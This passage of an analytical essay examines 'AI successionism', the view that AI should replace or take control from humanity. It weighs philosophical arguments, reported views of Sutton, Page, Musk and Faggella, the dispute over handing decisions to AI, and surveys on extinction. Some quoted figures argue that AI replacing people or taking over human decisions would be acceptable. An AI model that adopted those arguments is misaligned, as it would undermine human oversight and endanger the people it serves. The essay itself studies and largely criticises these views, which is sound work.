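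Cohen doesn't say that existing things should never be replaced by better ones, and he gives no formula for how much better a replacement must be. His argument also isn't specific to humans. A Neanderthal could have used it against our ancestors, and conscious machines could use it against whatever people or other machines wanted to replace them with. I don't think either point is an objection to the argument, though the Neanderthal case may be uncomfortable for anyone who is glad to exist.

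Cohen's conservatism can support the continuation of evolution, which is the highest good according to the process claim, even though evolution works by replacing things. Evolution on Earth is itself old and valuable, so an admirer could ask people to conserve it. She would then have a reason to protect the forests and reefs where it is going on, but no particular reason to start a different evolutionary process in a data centre.

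### If humanity is doomed anyway

Loyalty to humanity and Cohen's conservatism both assume that humans could continue. Lavazza and Vilaça ask what people should do if they can't, for example because the climate has changed beyond repair. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane that humanity's disappearance would matter a great deal. Kahane says that a thing's importance depends on how much of the surrounding value it accounts for. If nothing beyond the Earth has value, life on Earth accounts for all the value there is, and humans presumably account for most of that. Oddly, this means we would become less important if astronomers discovered a happy civilisation somewhere else, although nothing about us would have changed.

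Lavazza and Vilaça think conscious robots are probably a long way off, so they ask whether robots that felt nothing would be worth leaving behind as our successors. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who studies a sick girl closely enough to take her place if she dies. They conclude that such robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about us. The robots could behave well towards each other and might one day restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

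The second possibility seems much more important. Machines that could bring back conscious life would be valuable in the way a seed bank is. If none of them could feel anything, it is hard to see why their politeness to one another in the meantime would matter.

Even a committed opponent of succession could support this plan, just as a woman with no living relatives can leave her house to a friend without being disloyal to her family. But there would probably be too few robots for everyone to have a copy, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça fear that an emergency would leave no time for a democratic decision, and suggest using a machine-learning system to choose with less bias. Somebody would still have to specify what makes a good candidate, and people would disagree about that just as much.

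### The people who are alive now

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's contractualism rules out complaints from people who will never be born. She also rejects the loss of civilisation as a reason why extinction is wrong, because nobody can complain on civilisation's behalf. That leaves the harm to people alive at the time, which depends a lot on how humanity ends.

| How humanity ends | What people could object to |
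|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | Death, and probably fear and pain |
| Someone secretly makes everyone infertile | Losing the chance to have children, and the misery of being the last |
| Machines take over all the work, and people slowly lose their income and influence | Poverty and powerlessness, even if nobody intended either |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | Perhaps nothing, unless people come to regret it |

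If Scheffler is right about how much we depend on people coming after us, even the free decision could make the last generation's lives much worse, although they would have chosen it.

Sutton says that change should be voluntary, but hardly any real path to succession would be chosen by everyone it would affect. A company that builds a machine capable of displacing everyone makes a choice for eight billion people. If it takes a 1% risk of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and most people would want a say in whether to take that risk.

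It is harder to know what sort of say they should have. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be about 8,000 people, and a rule that let any of them block a change would also have blocked vaccines and railways. A majority vote is a fair way to settle taxes, but it can't justify killing the minority. The sensible rule is probably somewhere between unanimity and a simple majority, and requires more agreement when the possible harm is deadlier and harder to undo. By that standard, replacing humanity needs more agreement than almost anything else people could do, and the staff of a few companies can't provide it.

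People who want to change themselves have claims too. Someone who wants her mind uploaded can fairly ask why her neighbours should decide for her. But she may be agreeing to her own death while expecting to wake up in a computer. Torres argues that an uploaded mind wouldn't be the same person, because a program can run in France and China at once and a person can't be in both places. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, calls uploading a very expensive form of suicide. Torres's argument isn't conclusive, since a person might survive as two people who then live separate lives.

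### Would coexistence last?

Many of these problems would disappear if humans and artificial minds could share the world. But Torres thinks posthumans would find us useless and wasteful, and sees no reason to expect us to last more than "a brief moment".

Robin Hanson has pointed out that simpler life persists beside complex life, as bacteria do. This is a good reply to the claim that superior creatures always eliminate inferior ones. But bacteria survive partly because they can live in places and on foods that larger organisms can't use, and partly because larger organisms need them. Humans are large and need farmland and fresh water, so a closer comparison might be with wild mammals, which have long lived beside a more intelligent species. In 2018 the biologist Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated that wild species make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals, with humans and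 their livestock making up the rest.

Usefulness doesn't guarantee survival either. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because a tractor could do their work for less than the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, and live on the rent and dividends when nobody needs their labour, as many retired people do. If people kept their property after artificial minds arrived, they could live comfortably without being useful. So Torres's conclusion depends on whether more powerful beings would respect the rights of weaker ones, and the historical record is mixed at best.

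Torres also seems to assume that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, but people keep plenty of useless things, including ruined castles and Cohen's eraser. Keeping humans could also take very few resources. If machines collected all the Sun's light, leaving the Earth its usual share would mean giving up about one part in two billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that the small size of this share is no reason to expect them to leave it, just as a man with $170 billion won't give a stranger $77 merely because it is an equally tiny part of his fortune. Yudkowsky is right about this, so the successors would have to care about us at least a little, or have made a promise they couldn't easily break.

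If they did care, competition among them probably wouldn't force them to stop. The musical lineage, with its 1% handicap, took 69 generations to fall to half the size of its rivals. A lineage that gave up one part in two billion for the sake of humans would take more than a billion generations to fall that far behind.

But that assumes the machines have already spread through the solar system. While they still depended on Earth for land, power and metals, leaving it to us would mean giving up nearly everything they had. Coexistence would therefore be hardest to maintain in the early years, when people would also have the least experience of living with the machines.

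## Who holds the view today, and how common is it?

A few people have defended on the record the idea that AI should replace humanity, but nobody has counted how many hold this view. The available evidence is weak, and people on both sides tend to quote it as if it were stronger.

### The symposium in New York

The best first-hand account is Sigal Samuel's report for Vox on Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. She writes that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy. Faggella's talk got loud applause. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

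If Faggella was right about the people in the room, he was probably right about the rest of the country too. The symposium was invitation-only and was held to discuss this one idea, so we can infer little from the applause about AI researchers in general. Attending didn't imply agreement either, since Carson was there, and so was Samuel, who opposes the view.

A couple of dozen people went on to a hotel balcony for drinks, and they disagreed. Some were transhumanists who wanted humanity to continue in an improved form. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with us, and expected only a select group of people to make it through. Of the guests Samuel describes, only the AI company researcher mentioned earlier said it would be all right if no humans survived. Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so others can't ask him how seriously he meant it. Still, a reporter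 heard him say it, which is better evidence than most on this subject.

Samuel concludes that the view isn't fringe and is becoming highly influential. Part of her evidence is that the investor Marc Andreessen listed accelerationist thinkers among his "patron saints", Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator put "e/acc" (effective accelerationism) in his social media profile, and OpenAI's Sam Altman posted to Guillaume Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". This shows that effective accelerationism was fashionable, but hardly shows that these men want machines to replace humanity. Altman may well have been joking, and Andreessen's list comes from a 2023 manifesto in which he also insists that machines work for people.

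### The "Cheerful Apocalyptics"

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price about people in AI who aren't troubled by the thought of AI pushing humanity aside, whom he calls the Cheerful Apocalyptics. In extracts that Slashdot reproduced in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price describes their view as "a niche position in the AI world" and says it has some influential believers.

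His strongest evidence is an interview with Richard Sutton, who went further than his usual argument that succession is inevitable. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought it would be OK. This is the replacement claim in conditional form, so someone could agree with Sutton while doubting that people hold the universe back.

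The evidence about Google's co-founder Larry Page is older and second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and wanted people to let the best minds win. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, places the conversation at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Musk therefore isn't the only witness to Page's opinions, but Tegmark isn't neutral either. He helped found an institute that campaigns on AI risk, and Musk has funded it. Of the people in Price's essay, Page comes closest to the process claim because he appeals to evolution itself, though he could consider the next step desirable without considering it the highest good.

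Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that he often heard such ideas from AI researchers at dinners and parties. He said some of them think that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "reprehensible mind virus". He added that the number who believe this "is small", but that they hold very influential positions. Lanier gave no names or figures, but he is probably right that the number is small, since a critic of the view has little reason to understate how many people hold it.

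Landymore's headline is misleading. Sutton spoke openly, in an interview with a national newspaper, and said he could accept humanity's end under certain conditions, not that he hoped for it.

A small number of believers could still matter a great deal. In a podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, a guest argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions for all of civilisation. This is less worrying because the best-known successionists don't run the leading companies. Sutton has a start-up, Faggella has a research and publishing firm, and Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019. Musk does run a leading AI company, which is why people paid so much attention to one sentence he posted in October 2026.

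### Musk's bootloader

Torres collects several reactions to Musk's post about success for a "biological bootloader". The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. Ruxandra Teslo's reading was milder. She thought Musk seemed to have made peace with the possibility of replacement. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, interprets the post as saying that being replaced would be a good fate for humanity.

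Musk had used the same image in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. He has since called that role a success, which suggests that he has changed his mind.

But he has also recently repeated his old prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors", as Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Pets are usually well fed but don't run the household, so this prediction describes coexistence without human control. Mills adds that Musk has backed technology to join human brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage, which would be transformation. His remarks therefore fit at least three different futures. He may not have decided which he wants or expects, and it would be premature to count him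 as a supporter of replacement because of one post.

### The argument over handover

The larger dispute that autumn was about handover, in which humans survive but AI makes the major decisions. In the same Axios report, Mills writes, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that "a consensus has developed among some employees" at Anthropic. These employees expect people to cede authority safely to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it, and they often think this would be right. It is unclear from this wording how many employees agree.

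Mills also cites remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. An old company slide, disclosed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mills also reports that Amodei expected that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and that Anthropic says it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

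Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. This answers some of Mills's evidence, since a machine that makes a life-critical decision in a hospital isn't governing anyone. Distributing a society's resources does look like governing, although Amodei had offered it only as one possibility. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks.

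Almost everyone in the dispute had something to gain. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, who publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic, run competing AI efforts. Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". But Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he replied, according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

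Outside observers disagree about the denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and says the slide was the closest thing to contrary evidence he could find. Williams doesn't believe the denial, and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Both could be partly right, because a chief executive can sincerely reject a view that some of his colleagues hold.

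None of this is evidence of support for replacement. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares one kind of handover to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom and always nods along, so the vizier may never have to overrule him. A courtier might favour this arrangement because she wants the boy to survive. Similarly, many people favour handover because they fear that everyone will die and think a benevolent AI offers the best protection. They include some of the firmest opponents of replacement, so counting them as successionists would be a mistake.

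People can expect handover without favouring it. Ball calls handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles, but he told Mills, "People don't always think it's good." Mowshowitz notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the supposed consensus.

Teslo distinguishes handover from replacement. She finds support for handover "alarmingly common" among the people she meets, but says that successionism doesn't seem to be popular and that most of these people want humanity to survive. Handover could still lead to replacement, since a powerful enough AI might later decide that it had no use for us. But people often support things that risk disaster without wanting the disaster, just as drivers accept the risk of a crash without wanting one.

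### Where the percentages come from

Two claims circulate in these arguments, neither of which comes from a survey. One is that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement, and the other is that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours handover.

The first figure seems to come from personal impressions. In 2024 a safety researcher estimated, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. People who repeat such figures tend to drop the "maybe" and the lower end of the range.

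Hundreds of conversations with colleagues may not show how common the view is, because someone who works on AI risk doesn't meet developers at random and has to judge whether a person who says something shocking over dinner really means it. In a random sample of 300 developers, a view held by 1% would turn up about three times and one held by 10% about 30 times, so that many conversations would easily be enough to tell the two apart.

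The estimate also groups together people who care more about their own goals than about humanity, people who think humanity deserves to be punished, and people who regard AIs as our children. Only some of them would accept the successor claim. A developer who would risk everyone's life to get rich, for example, need not hold any view about evolution.

Williams says the figure for handover is Teslo's estimate, and she thinks support is even higher inside the AI companies. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay, which is long enough to notice that people often express a view but too short to tell whether a third or a sixth of them hold it.

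Opponents also guess at how common the view is. Torres writes that about 8.3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Most people probably don't, but this figure is rhetoric rather than a measurement, and the symposium alone included some people who do.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask what they expect rather than what they would welcome. The largest, in late 2023, asked 2,778 researchers how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. The worst category was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and the median researcher gave it a 5% chance. A researcher who thought extinction would be fine if better minds took over had no obvious way to say so.

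A useful survey would have to ask several separate questions, because people can accept a risk without wanting the outcome. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* includes a social media exchange between Michael Druggan and his critics, in which he wrote of passing the torch to a more intelligent species. When someone said they would rather their child lived, he called this selfish. But he also wrote that in his ideal future humans and superintelligence would coexist peacefully, and that extinction wasn't good in itself. He thought superintelligence was valuable enough to be worth the risk. If a survey asked him only whether AI should replace humanity, he might answer yes or no.

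Polls of the public come somewhat closer. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, polled 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, so the poll's wording deserves some suspicion. The result also doesn't show what people who want AI to be controllable would think of a safe machine that would make a better heir than their grandchildren.

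Psychologists have studied how people judge human extinction in general. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested an idea of Derek Parfit's. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone destroys the whole human future.

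Schubert and his colleagues used a catastrophe that kills either 80% of people or all of them. They asked participants to rank the three outcomes from best to worst, and then to say which of the two differences was greater. People who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In all, the studies had 2,507 participants from the British and American public and among British students. Different groups read different versions of the story, with these results in one British sample:

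| What the catastrophe does | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% |
| Kills zebras | 44% |
| Makes people infertile but kills nobody | 47% |
| Kills people, when survivors would have gone on to build a utopia | 77% |

In another of the studies, nearly four in five Americans thought humanity should try to prevent its own extinction, so the first row doesn't show that most people are indifferent to it. Killing 80% of people would mean more than six billion deaths, and most participants thought those deaths were a greater loss than the further loss of the remaining fifth and everyone who might have come later. They were apparently thinking mainly about the victims. More participants cared about the end of the species when the victims were zebras or when nobody died.

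The infertility version is the closest to Derek Shiller's proposal, in which humanity dies out without anyone being killed. But nobody in the story chose to be infertile, and no artificial minds took over afterwards, so the study can't show whether people would see such minds as a replacement for what they had lost. The last row shows that participants cared much more about the future when they knew it would be wonderful. A successionist might find this encouraging, but the participants were imagining a wonderful future for humans.

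Newer research suggests that people take extinction seriously but don't put preventing it above everything else. In *How important is the end of humanity?*, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and two colleagues report five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to be society's top priority. Someone who held the process claim would presumably want prevention to be the top priority at much lower odds, unless she was confident that machines would continue evolution.

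### Why might the view spread among people building AI?

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an explanation in *The memetics of AI successionism* (2025). Memetics treats ideas as things that people copy from one another, so that some spread and others die out, much as genes do. Kulveit's account runs roughly like this:

1. A person who builds AI and suspects that it could destroy humanity is in an uncomfortable position, because she also wants to think of herself as good.
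2. She will find it easier to accept ideas that relieve the discomfort, and will be more likely to pass them on.
3. The ingredients of such ideas are already popular. People say that humans are cruel and destructive, that moral concern should extend to more kinds of being, that AIs are our children, and that nobody can stop progress.
4. As people combine these ingredients in different ways, the combinations that make humanity's replacement seem noble or inevitable spread the furthest.

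The resulting ideology can arise without anyone designing it, and a researcher can sincerely believe each part of it. Even so, the comfort it gives her can help explain why she didn't look harder for objections.

This is plausible, and it would explain why the same few arguments keep turning up together, but it doesn't fit everyone. Hans Moravec was looking forward to machine successors in the 1980s, when his robots had trouble crossing a room, so it is very unlikely that he was soothing a fear that they were about to kill everyone. A worried researcher can also relieve the discomfort by resigning, switching to safety work, or deciding that the danger is exaggerated. Kulveit's account would be more convincing if successionism turned out to be more common among people who build AI than among people who know just as much about it and don't, but nobody seems to have checked.

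Kulveit also suggests opposing ideas that might spread, such as leaving the decision to wiser people in the future. One reader of his post tried to condense these into slogans, including "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get".

Even if Kulveit is right about how successionism spreads, the view could still be true. A man who wants his aunt's house may believe, mainly for that reason, that she left it to him. She may still have done so, and he can find out by reading the will. Similarly, people have to judge the case for artificial successors by its premises, whatever drew its supporters to it.

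The explanation does weaken the argument, sometimes suggested by successionists, that others should take succession seriously because the people who know AI best have come to accept it. If those people would find the idea comforting whether or not it was true, their agreement is poor evidence for it.

But successionists can make a similar argument about everyone else. Natural selection would have left humans attached to their own kind whether or not that attachment is justified, so the fact that nearly everyone shares it is poor evidence too. The researchers who talk about a "mind virus" are making the same kind of argument as Kulveit, but more rudely.
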